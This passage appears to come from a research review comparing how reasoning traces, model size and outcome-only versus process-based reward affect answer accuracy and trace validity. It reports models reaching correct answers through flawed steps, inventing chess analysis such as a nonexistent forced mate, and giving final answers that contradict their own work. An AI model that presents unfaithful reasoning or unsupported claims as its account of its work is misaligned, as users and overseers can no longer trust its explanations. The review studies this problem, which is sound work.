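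Islam and colleagues then made the task harder in two ways. First, they added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain. Most models remained accurate, but R1-distilled Llama-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4 E2B fell to 80%. Three of the five instruction-tuned models dropped below 95% at some point, so at least these three were not answering "True" to everything.

The models had more trouble with a contradiction. The researchers added a rule stating that an item in the middle of a five-step chain was false, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The table leaves out Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had very few usable trials.

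| Smaller models | Clean chain, 128 steps | Chain with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned models | 100% each | 0% each |
| Gemma 4 12B, with reasoning | 100% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 42.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 95% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 95% | 67.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 70% | 72.5% |

The two columns show opposite trends. R1-distilled Llama-8B had the worst score on clean chains and the best on contradictions. One would expect this if the models differ partly in how readily they answer "True", which helps with clean chains and hurts with contradictory ones. With so few models, the pattern could be a coincidence, but a version of the test with a mix of correct answers would settle the question. Islam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for balanced answers.

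They also acknowledge that the prompt never instructed the models to answer "Indeterminate" when rules conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible. The zero scores show that instruction-tuned models followed the chain despite the contradiction, but not necessarily that they couldn't detect it. Larger size didn't change this. Two instruction-tuned models with 24B and 27B parameters together got one of 640 contradictory prompts right.

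### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tests models on arithmetic problems. Each problem gives two starting numbers and a list of steps, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results, so a model can't pass by repeating one word. Across 15 models and 55,000 problems, the share of problems where the first answer was correct fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps.

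| Model | Correct, all lengths | Fall in share of problems answered, 5 to 95 steps | Rise in traces with too few steps, 5 to 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 15.3 points | 39.8 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 2.0% | −4.8 points | 7.0 points |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 3.9% | 36.9 points | 17.3 points |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 19.7% | 60.8 points | 45.8 points |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 31.0% | 24.5 points | 16.5 points |
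| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6% | 4.4 points | 53.8 points |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0% | 15.5 points | 23.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 13.3 points | 2.7 points |

The same version of Mistral-7B scored 100% on 128 steps of "if A then B" but 1.5% on the arithmetic task. In the logic task, a model has to carry forward only "true", while the arithmetic task produces a new number at every step, and later steps may need it.

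Accuracy improves with size across the three R1-distilled Qwen models, but training seems to matter at least as much. OpenThinker2-7B, another reasoning model, scored more than twice as high as R1-distilled Qwen-7B and came within 8 points of Kimi-K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

Other factors besides length also lowered accuracy. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, average accuracy was about 24 points lower than in the simplest setting. It was 22 points lower when problems mixed all four operations than when they used only one. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some multiplication problems produce numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, so the steps become harder, and the chance of a mistake must grow with the size of the numbers.

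The averages don't follow the compounding formula. A score of 63% at 5 steps implies about 91% accuracy per step, which would leave almost no correct answers at 95 steps, yet the models got 20% right. Averaging easy and hard cases can produce this pattern. If the models always failed on a third of the problems and got 98.75% of steps right on the rest, they would score 63% at 5 steps and 20% at 95. Fitting one value of p to an average can therefore be badly misleading.

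Panda and colleagues counted the steps in each trace but did not check whether they were valid, so their results give A but not E. There may be a validity gap, because they rounded answers to three decimal places and repeated multiplication of two numbers between 0 and 1 soon gives 0.000, so a model could skip most of the steps and still answer correctly.

The opposite also happened, when a response had a valid derivation but a wrong final answer. On one five-step problem whose answer was 8, Mistral-7B first answered 12, then worked through the steps correctly to 8, but gave 12 again as its final answer. Models seldom gave a correct answer after a wrong first one. Accepting any answer in the response, not just the first, raised average accuracy by only about 0.03 points.

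### Wrong answers, missing answers and token limits

A model can fail a problem by giving a wrong answer or no readable answer. Averaged over the 15 models, the share of problems with a readable answer fell by about 25 points as problems grew from 5 to 95 steps, while accuracy fell by 43 points. If both averages cover the same problems, missing answers account for roughly 25 of the lost points and wrong answers for the other 18.

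R1-distilled Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking each lost more than 55 points of accuracy, but they failed in different ways. The R1-distilled model gave fewer readable answers, and this drop is large enough to explain almost all of its loss. Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept answering, but more of its answers were wrong and more of its traces had too few steps. Skipped steps are a plausible cause of its errors, although the count relies on the model labelling its steps, and a trace that combines two steps in one line can still be valid.

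Token limits don't fully explain the missing answers. Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and, when a model reached that limit without a correct answer, ran the problem again with the longest context the model supports. They do not report how many of the missing answers also reached the longer limit. A model can also stop too early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a version of Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned on another model's traces, that left 78.9% of its traces on grade-school mathematics problems unfinished without reaching the token limit, so a higher limit would not have helped.

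The prompt may also have caused some failures. It required models to show every step but to output only the tagged answer. It used 42 to illustrate the answer format, and in one of the paper's examples Olmo 3 7B Think answered 42 to a problem whose answer was 8. The model's overall score of 2.0% is hard to believe as a measure of its arithmetic ability, since an Olmo 3 7B model trained on reasoning traces had solved 94.4% of the competition problems in MATH.

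Islam and colleagues handled token limits differently, by excluding cut-off responses. All 20 of R1-distilled Llama-8B's responses on the longest chains counted, so its six failures there were real errors rather than cut-off responses. The same rule inflates the score of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose 100% on those chains is based on only three usable trials out of 20. Responses that finish in time may also come from easier problems. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a test on grade-school mathematics with a 512-token limit, in which models got 99.0% of the finished responses right and 31.8% of the cut-off ones. Excluding the cut-off responses would have given a score of 99.0%, regardless of how many there were.

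## The same models with short and long reasoning

Switching on thinking kept the Qwen3 models accurate late in the running-sum task. The switch changes the prompt but not the model's weights, and the prompt determines whether the model writes a long trace before its reply. Any difference in the results therefore comes from writing the trace.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to write long traces, and that training stays in the weights when thinking is off, so the short answers may be better or worse than they would have been without it. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would need to compare a model before and after it, with both versions writing about the same amount. Comparing an ordinary chat model that answers briefly with a reasoning model that writes at length doesn't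 separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing more.

Comparisons with fixed weights also can't measure the validity gap of a short response that is a bare answer, because it contains no steps to grade.

### Reworded questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave six Qwen3 models the same questions in several wordings, with thinking on and off. The questions came from two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition problems), and two factual ones, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so a changed answer should come from the new wording.

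The table gives the results on GSM8K, with thinking off and then on. The last column shows, among the questions a model got right in the original wording, the share for which the model's most common result across the rewordings was wrong.

| Model | Correct in the original wording | Correct in every wording | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.7% → 84.0% | 22.2% → 45.9% | 16.0% → 7.6% |
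| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.1% → 90.5% | 47.1% → 58.2% | 7.9% → 4.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% → 95.2% | 59.6% → 72.6% | 3.2% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2% → 95.9% | 62.3% → 72.8% | 3.5% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.6% → 95.5% | 68.1% → 74.2% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.2% → 95.4% | 67.9% → 71.1% | 3.2% → 2.5% |

Both size and thinking help. The 0.6B model with thinking does about as well as the 1.7B model without it, and the 1.7B model with thinking does about as well as the 4B model without it. The 4B model with thinking beats the 32B model without it in all three columns. Thinking adds less for the larger models, which already answer nearly all the questions correctly in their original wording.

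Many answers still change with the wording. Qwen3 8B with thinking gets 95.9% of the original questions right, but only 72.8% right in every wording. Faulty paraphrases probably account for some of this gap. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases they examined, and each question had about 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty, spread at random across questions, about half of the questions would have at least one. The same model was correct in every wording on 94.2% of the MATH-500 problems, which are harder, and this also suggests a problem with the GSM8K paraphrases. A stricter filter raised agreement to about 97.7%, but Faghih and colleagues still found a substantial difference between the best and worst wordings. The last column of the table is less sensitive to faulty paraphrases, since a single bad one can't outweigh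 the rest.

On TruthfulQA, thinking raised the 8B model's accuracy from 47.4% to 72.9%, and the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording from 31.9% to 61.5%. The 0.6B model hardly improved (20.4% to 21.3%), although thinking had helped it more than any other model on GSM8K. The scores with thinking off and on cover different numbers of questions (382 and 262 for the 8B model). If the missing questions were harder than average, the benefit of thinking is smaller than it looks.

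Average accuracy can hide most of the instability. With thinking turned off, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, both on the original questions and when judged by its most common result across the rewordings. Yet its result changed on 23.1% of the questions. As many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and others changed between a wrong answer and a refusal.

### Why consistency is not validity

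On SimpleQA, the most consistent Qwen3 model was the 0.6B with thinking off, but it was also the least useful. It declined to answer 90.3% of the original questions and got the rest wrong. Its result differed between the original and the rewordings on only 9.1% of questions, the lowest rate for any of the six models in either mode. With thinking on, it attempted more questions but still got almost none right, and its result changed on 28.4%. Thinking also made the 8B, 14B and 32B models less consistent. None of the Qwen3 models got more than 5% of the SimpleQA questions right.

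If a model gives different answers to two wordings of exactly the same question, at least one answer is wrong, and the trace behind it must contain an invalid step or disagree with the answer. Consistent answers don't show that the traces are valid, because a model can repeat the same false step for every wording.

Changed answers also don't measure the validity gap, because an answer that changes from right to wrong no longer counts toward it. Faghih and colleagues graded only the answers, so their results show how thinking affects A but not E.

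### Brief answers and brief analysis

A much smaller amount of extra writing can also make a large difference. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with two prompts. The concise prompt asked only for the final answer, and the analysis prompt asked for two to four short steps first. Both told the model to write "Insufficient information" if it was uncertain. The 7B model's responses were about seven times as long with the analysis prompt.

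An automatic evaluator sorted the responses into five categories: unreadable, abstained, correct, partly correct and "Full Hallucination". A partly correct answer shared enough words with the reference answer. "Full Hallucination" covered all other wrong answers, including those with arithmetic slips as well as those with invented facts, because the evaluator didn't check the steps.

The next table shows the change from the concise prompt to the analysis prompt. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out abstentions and unreadable responses.

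| Model | Correct | Full Hallucination | Abstained | Correct share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.7% → 32.9% | 54.4% → 43.7% | 24.7% → 21.9% | 26% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% → 32.2% | 20.1% → 26.2% | 65.1% → 40.1% | 37% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% → 34.4% | 12.7% → 20.3% | 71.1% → 44.0% | 55% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.5% → 30.2% | 16.1% → 12.7% | 58.9% → 56.4% | 53% → 69% |

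Analysis raised correctness by 13.2 points at 1.5B, 20.1 at 3B, 18.6 at 7B and 11.7 at 14B. Full Hallucinations fell at 1.5B and 14B but rose by 6.1 points at 3B and 7.6 at 7B. Correct and wrong answers both rose at 3B and 7B because these models abstained much less when they wrote out some steps. Per 100 questions, the 7B model abstained on about 27 fewer and gave about 19 more correct answers, 8 more wrong ones and 1 more partly correct one.

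The other two models abstained about equally often with both prompts, so a change in abstention doesn't explain their extra correct answers. The 1.5B model gave fewer wrong answers. For the 14B model, about half of the improvement matches a fall in unreadable responses from 6.1% to zero, which has more to do with format than with reasoning.

The fall in abstentions is enough to explain the totals. At every size, a larger share of attempted answers was correct with analysis than without it. Ding and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can help a model gather support for an answer but can also prolong an unsupported one, and that may happen in some traces.

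With analysis, the 7B model gives 18.6 more correct answers and 7.6 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so analysis is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A student checking homework would probably accept that tradeoff, but a pharmacist might prefer the model without analysis, which abstains more often.

With analysis, all four models got between 30% and 34% of the questions right, and the 14B model got the fewest. But the larger models also abstained more, and the share of attempted answers that were correct rose steadily from 42% at 1.5B to 69% at 14B. About 61% of the test questions came from HotpotQA, so these averages mostly reflect its multi-hop questions. Across both prompts and all four sizes, the models abstained on 68% of those questions.

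None of these categories measures the validity gap, because a correct answer that follows a flawed analysis still counts as "Correct".

Ding and colleagues also looked for signs of checking in the models' internal activity. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect seven roles in that activity, including committing to an answer and verifying it. Verification was about 4.2 times as strong as commitment in traces that ended in a correct answer, but the two were about equal in traces that ended in a Full Hallucination. The method may account for part of this difference, because the probes' training labels depended partly on how the evaluator had classified the response.

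In another test, the 1.5B model reviewed responses that the probes had flagged as risky. The questions contained misleading material, such as false premises or wrong calculations. A structured review reduced the failure rate from 76.0% to 71.0%, and a generic request to review the response reduced it to 72.0%. The one-point difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Extra reasoning helped a little here, unlike self-critique in Advani's tests.

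### Long reasoning for text classification

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared several ways of prompting models to classify texts, including direct answers, short reasoning and long reasoning. They conclude that long reasoning helps small models little and large models much more. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose only from 80.44% to 80.70%.

The first of those figures is the score when the model writes several short chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote, not the score for direct answers.

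| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Direct answer | One short chain | Vote over several chains | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 78.5% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| Question types | 80.2% | 78.9% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Sentiment | 92.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Irony | 49.1% | 66.5% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| Sarcasm | 32.1% | 58.6% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| Average | 66.4% | 75.7% | 80.4% | 80.7% |

Long reasoning added 14.3 points to Qwen3-8B's score compared with direct answers, more than it added for any of the five larger models. It added 5.5 points for Kimi-K2, 5.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.4 for GPT-5.2, and it lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max by less than a point. These results don't support the conclusion that only large models benefit, but they also can't establish that small models generally benefit more, because Qwen3-8B was the only small model that Guo and colleagues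 tested with long reasoning.

Most of the gain came from irony and sarcasm, and it reflects the weakness of the direct answers as much as the benefit of reasoning. Each task has only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%, but Qwen3-8B's direct answers scored 32.1% on sarcasm. The model must have heavily favoured the wrong label, and reasoning reduced that bias. Reasoning hurt Llama-3.1-8B, whose sarcasm score fell from 77.5% with direct answers to 56.2% with one short chain of reasoning.

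The comparison with voting still shows that several short chains can do as well as one long one. Judging by the paper's efficiency scores, though, long reasoning used about half as many tokens as voting. The researchers capped the long responses at 2,048 tokens, and a higher limit might have changed the result. As in the other fixed-weight comparisons, they graded the labels and not the reasoning behind them.

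### Correct judgments with poor justification

*ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) did grade the support for each answer, but its comparisons don't hold the weights fixed. It gave models logs of students' clicks in two educational simulations, one set in a pharmacy and one about how solutions absorb light. The models had to judge how closely each student followed certain strategies, such as changing only one variable at a time, and cite evidence from the log.

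GPT-5-mini graded these judgments after the researchers had checked its grades against those of human experts. A judgment was correct if it matched a label derived from fixed rules. It was justified if the cited actions were in the log and supported the level the model stated, even if that level was wrong.

In the chemistry simulation, Qwen3-80B-Thinking scored 0.81 on correctness but 0.51 on justification. 45% of its judgments met all the criteria, which also included completeness and clarity. So about 36% were correct but failed another criterion, usually justification. This resembles a validity gap of 36 points, except that the grader assessed a written explanation rather than the model's full reasoning trace.

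The model seems to have struggled mainly with finding the evidence. To justify a judgment in this simulation, it had to extract exact counts of the student's experiments from a long log. When Radmehr and colleagues supplied the counts, justification rose from 0.51 to 0.83 while correctness hardly changed. The share of judgments that met every criterion rose to 70%, which cut the gap to about 12 points. Missing information therefore explains most of the gap, at least for this model and task.

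Smaller models had the same weakness. In the chemistry simulation, the 4B, 30B and 80B Thinking models scored about 0.3 higher on correctness than on justification. In the pharmacy simulation, where a judgment often depends only on whether a student asked a particular question, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 0.84 on correctness and 0.92 on justification, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.51 and 0.48. Alibaba trained and released these as separate models, so the difference combines the effects of reasoning training and of writing more.

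The effect of size is equally hard to isolate. In the pharmacy simulation, the share of judgments that met every criterion was 79% for the 4B Thinking model, 85% for the 30B and 79% for the 80B. Radmehr and colleagues warn that the 80B model belongs to a newer generation, Qwen3-Next, and differs from the other two in training as well as size.

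## Rewarding the answer or the steps: experiments in chess and arithmetic

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning training by comparing the same small models before and after they learned to choose chess moves. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the move more than doubled the models' accuracy but made their written analysis worse. When training also rewarded the analysis, the models chose moves just as accurately and their analysis improved.

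Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree that rewarding only answers harms reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that it makes valid reasoning more common. Both results can be right, because valid traces can become more common while the validity gap widens.

### The first comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on those with the correct answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. Human annotators then checked the steps behind about 200 correct answers from each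 model for major mistakes.

| Training | A | E/A | A − E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | 76.5% | 80.2% | 15.1 points |
| Human solutions | 77.7% | 88.6% | 8.9 points |
| Human solutions, then own solutions with correct answers | 79.8% | 87.9% | 9.7 points |
| Human solutions, then a learned reward model | 87.3% | 96.6% | 3.0 points |

The first two models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained only on outcomes had a much wider validity gap. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. For the outcome-trained model, the share of correct answers with a flawed trace was 7.9% when both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% when only one did. For the model that imitated human solutions, the corresponding shares were 4.8% and 18.0%.

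One solution reached the correct answer despite a false step. The problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12.

The reward model in the last row of the table was a second language model that learned to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the correct answer. It was trained without human judgments of steps, yet its predictions agreed with such judgments 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. A model can therefore learn something about steps from final answers, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads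 to a wrong answer. The researchers expected the two kinds of feedback to differ more in other subjects.

### How GRPO scores a trace

Many recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train R1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response receives a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each one:

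advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives four responses to the question about 15% of 80. An outcome-only reward gives 1 point for the correct answer. A combined reward, similar to the one Kim and colleagues used for arithmetic, adds half a point if the equation is true and half a point if the final answer matches the result in the trace.

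| Response | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 0.15 = 12, answer 12 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.34 |
| 80 × 0.2 = 12, answer 12 | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| 80 × 0.2 = 16, answer 16 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 80 × 0.15 = 8, answer 8 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.34 |

The outcome-only reward encourages the flawed trace in the second row as strongly as the valid one in the first. The combined reward still encourages the flawed trace, but only a third as much. It also misses the mistake in the third row, where 0.2 is the wrong rate, because the equation itself is true.

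Basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the feedback on individual steps is very rough. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in responses with incorrect answers were right. An outcome-only reward would encourage the wrong steps in the correct responses and discourage the right steps in the incorrect ones.

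### Training models to analyze chess positions

Chess suits this kind of experiment because a program can check much of what a model writes about a position. Kim and colleagues started with models that already had reasoning training, including Qwen3-8B and R1-distilled Llama-8B. They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 artificial traces built from positions that the chess engine Stockfish had analyzed.

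Each trace discusses the engine's three best moves. For each move, it covers captures, checks and forced mates, then gives a likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning. It ends by choosing the move with the highest chance of winning. In the paper's example, a rook captures a pawn on f4, which leaves Black 3.20 pawns ahead with an 87.03% chance of winning. (The paper's own conversion formula gives about 76% for that advantage, so the example may be only an illustration.)

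This fixed format lets a simple program find each claim and compare it with Stockfish's analysis or the rules of chess. The program scores each of seven subtasks from 0 to 1. A stated chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and the credit falls steadily to zero at a difference of 10 points. A missing claim gets no credit. The seventh subtask is consistency, which requires the model to choose the move with the highest chance of winning in its own trace.

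The models then practiced on chess puzzles, with GRPO and this total reward:

total reward = format + move quality + λ × (weighted average of the subtask scores)

The researchers set λ to 1, so the analysis could earn as many points as the move. For the outcome-only comparison, they left out the last term. The reward for move quality came from a separate chess network that estimated the chance of winning after the move, so a good second choice could earn nearly as much as the best move.

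During training, the weights on the subtasks shifted to favor those the model did worst on. If μ is a model's recent average score on a subtask, the weight is proportional to exp((1 − μ)/T), where T controls how strongly the weights differ. For example, if there were only two subtasks, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the weaker one would get 71% of the weight at T = 1. In practice, the models quickly learned to identify checks, and the weight on that subtask fell from 0.14 to its minimum of 0.05. The weight on predicting the continuation, the hardest subtask, rose to 0.24.

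### Better moves with worse analysis

The table shows how often each model chose the engine's best move, how far its stated chances of winning were from Stockfish's, and how often its choice was consistent with its own analysis. Each cell gives the results for fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by outcome-only training, and fine-tuning followed by process supervision.

| Model | Best move chosen (%) | Win-rate error (points) | Consistent choices (%) |
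|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 21.5 / 54.1 / 54.5 | 34.6 / 73.2 / 28.6 | 97.8 / 31.2 / 98.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2 / 53.4 / 53.6 | 31.0 / 45.2 / 21.8 | 96.1 / 72.1 / 97.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 / 54.6 / 54.4 | 36.3 / 100 / 23.8 | 96.4 / 0 / 96.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.8 / 51.4 / 52.2 | 44.6 / 99.9 / 25.0 | 92.9 / 0.1 / 97.9 |

Outcome-only training and process supervision produced almost the same move accuracy, so rewarding the analysis did not make the models worse at chess. The positions had 27 legal moves on average, so an accuracy above 50% is respectable. The two kinds of training affected the analysis very differently, especially in the smaller models.

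Kim and colleagues counted a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, so the 4B and 1.7B models, with errors of nearly 100 points, must have almost entirely stopped stating win rates. Their consistency probably fell to zero for the same reason, since the program had nothing to compare with the chosen move. Much of the damage was therefore missing analysis rather than false analysis. Similarly, Kim and colleagues conclude that nearly 70% of R1-distilled Llama-8B's moves contradicted its own win rates, but some of those traces may have contained no win rates.

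Outcome-only training also produced false analysis. In one position, the model wrote that a check led to a forced mate in 10, with a chance of winning above 99.99%, although no such mate existed. Qwen3-8B compared fewer moves too, and its average number of different candidates fell from 2.2 to 1.6. Process supervision raised the average to 3.1.

The analysis seems to deteriorate sooner in smaller models. According to the paper, the win-rate error passed 90 points by training step 200 for the 8B model, step 100 for the 4B and step 80 for the 1.7B. The 8B figure conflicts with the 45.2 points in the results table, unless the table uses an earlier version of the model. Either way, the 8B model kept much more of its analysis than the smaller two.

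Kim and colleagues do not report end-to-end accuracy, meaning how often a model chose the best move with every claim correct. That accuracy may be low even after process supervision. Qwen3-8B's win-rate estimates were still off by 21.8 points on average, and it described captures correctly only 61.5% of the time.

The tests also measured some of what process supervision had rewarded, so an improvement was to be expected. For a more independent test, three large language models rated the traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At about the same move accuracy, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 out of 5 with process supervision and 2.58 with outcome-only training that skipped the artificial traces. Part of this lead arose because the rating instructions called for higher clarity marks for traces with specific evaluations and win rates, which the process-supervised model had learned to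 include.

### The same comparison on word problems

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B and with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which had no reasoning training. Here, process supervision rewarded true equations and a final answer that matched the conclusion of the trace. The cells again show the results for fine-tuning alone, outcome-only training and process supervision.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | True equations (%) | Answer matches trace (%) |
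|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.6 / 76.0 / 76.3 | 63.8 / 65.8 / 90.5 | 82.1 / 62.1 / 88.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 52.8 / 72.1 / 72.2 | 66.9 / 61.8 / 97.4 | 85.1 / 73.1 / 95.8 |

Outcome-only training reduced consistency in Qwen3-0.6B, the main model in this test, but the share of true equations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The paper's abstract states that this training made both arithmetic and consistency worse, which is true of the base model but not of Qwen3-0.6B.

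After outcome-only training, 37.9% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers did not match the trace, but only 24.0% of its answers were wrong. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 13.9% of the questions had a correct answer that did not match the trace, so the trace must have reached a wrong conclusion or none. The same calculation gives no useful lower limit for the other two versions, so it can't show how much the validity gap changed.

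The model got 76% of the answers right, which is surprising given how many of its equations were marked false. Either many of its correct answers did not depend on the equations, or the checking program misread some valid ones. A person would need to read a sample of the traces to find out.

True equations are also a weak test of validity, because a trace can contain correct arithmetic on the wrong quantities, as many did in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment. So even with 90.5% of equations true, the model could have made many mistakes in setting up the problems.

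### The case for rewarding only the answer

Wen and colleagues began with a puzzling result about pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses has the correct answer. Reinforcement learning raises this chance when K is 1, but Yue and colleagues had found that the original model often catches up when K is large. Yue's group concluded that the training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

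Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K gives full credit for lucky answers. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Suppose a model writes ten responses. Four have the correct answer, and one of those four also has valid reasoning. If we pick five responses at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one has the correct answer, but a 50% chance that one has both the correct answer and valid reasoning. When K is 1, CoT-Pass@K is the same as end-to-end accuracy.

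They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, which are easier sets of competition problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

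One of the original model's lucky answers came from a geometry problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed its center on the curve, although the problem put it at the origin. It still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves and tracked the share of correct answers with valid reasoning. This share rose from the start of training on both easy and hard questions, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still had flawed reasoning.

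An 8B model graded each trace in these experiments three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for traces that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves. Repeated checks reduce random grading errors, but they don't help much if the grader misses the same flaw every time.

### Why valid traces and the validity gap can grow together

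Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their view. Let p be the share of responses with a valid trace. Let α be the chance that a valid trace leads to the correct answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. If α is greater than β, valid traces have a higher average reward than flawed ones. In a large group, the average advantages are:

- for valid traces, (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, which is positive
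- for flawed traces, −p(α − β)/σ, which is negative

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO should therefore make valid traces more common, even though it never checks them.

For example, suppose p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 30%. Out of 100 responses, 42 have the correct answer, 18 with a valid trace and 24 with a flawed one. The average advantage is about +0.97 for valid traces and −0.24 for flawed ones.

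However, the argument is about averages. The 24 flawed responses with the correct answer get the same positive advantage as the 18 valid ones. Suppose training doubles the probability of every response with a correct answer and makes those with a wrong answer correspondingly rarer.

| Out of 100 responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace, correct answer (E) | 18 | 36 |
| Flawed trace, correct answer (A − E) | 24 | 48 |
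| Valid trace, wrong answer | 2 | 0.6 |
| Flawed trace, wrong answer | 56 | 15.4 |
| Valid share of correct answers (E/A) | 43% | 43% |

Valid traces rise from 20% to about 37% of responses, as Wen and colleagues predict. But the validity gap doubles, and conditional validity stays the same.

Conditional validity improves only if training favors valid traces in some other way. Training on many questions might reinforce a valid method more than a lucky mistake, because the method works on many of them and the mistake usually works on only one. This might explain why Wen and colleagues saw conditional validity rise. But outcome-only training would also reinforce shortcuts that work on many questions, such as testing a few simple values in an inequality.

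A smaller model behaved much like the simplified example. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome-only rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30% of its correct answers had flawed reasoning. Because this share stayed roughly constant, the validity gap must have grown roughly in proportion to accuracy.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that conditional validity rose, even though both teams used the same collection of training problems. The teams used different models and graders, and possibly averaged their results differently. Wen and colleagues calculated the valid share for each question and then averaged over questions. An average over all correct responses would give more weight to hard questions as the model learned to solve them, and solutions to these questions may be flawed more often. Conditional validity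 could then improve on each question while the overall figure stayed flat.

Other studies of small models also find limited improvement. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that outcome-only training on GSM8K reduced certain errors in the steps, especially on problems the model had learned to solve. It measured only whether the steps were coherent, and a coherent trace can still be invalid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that OLMo-2-1B's single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.3 points during training, but its internal response to an arithmetic error in a trace did not change. This suggests that the model got better at producing correct solutions without getting better at recognizing arithmetic errors.

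### When the answer doesn't need the trace

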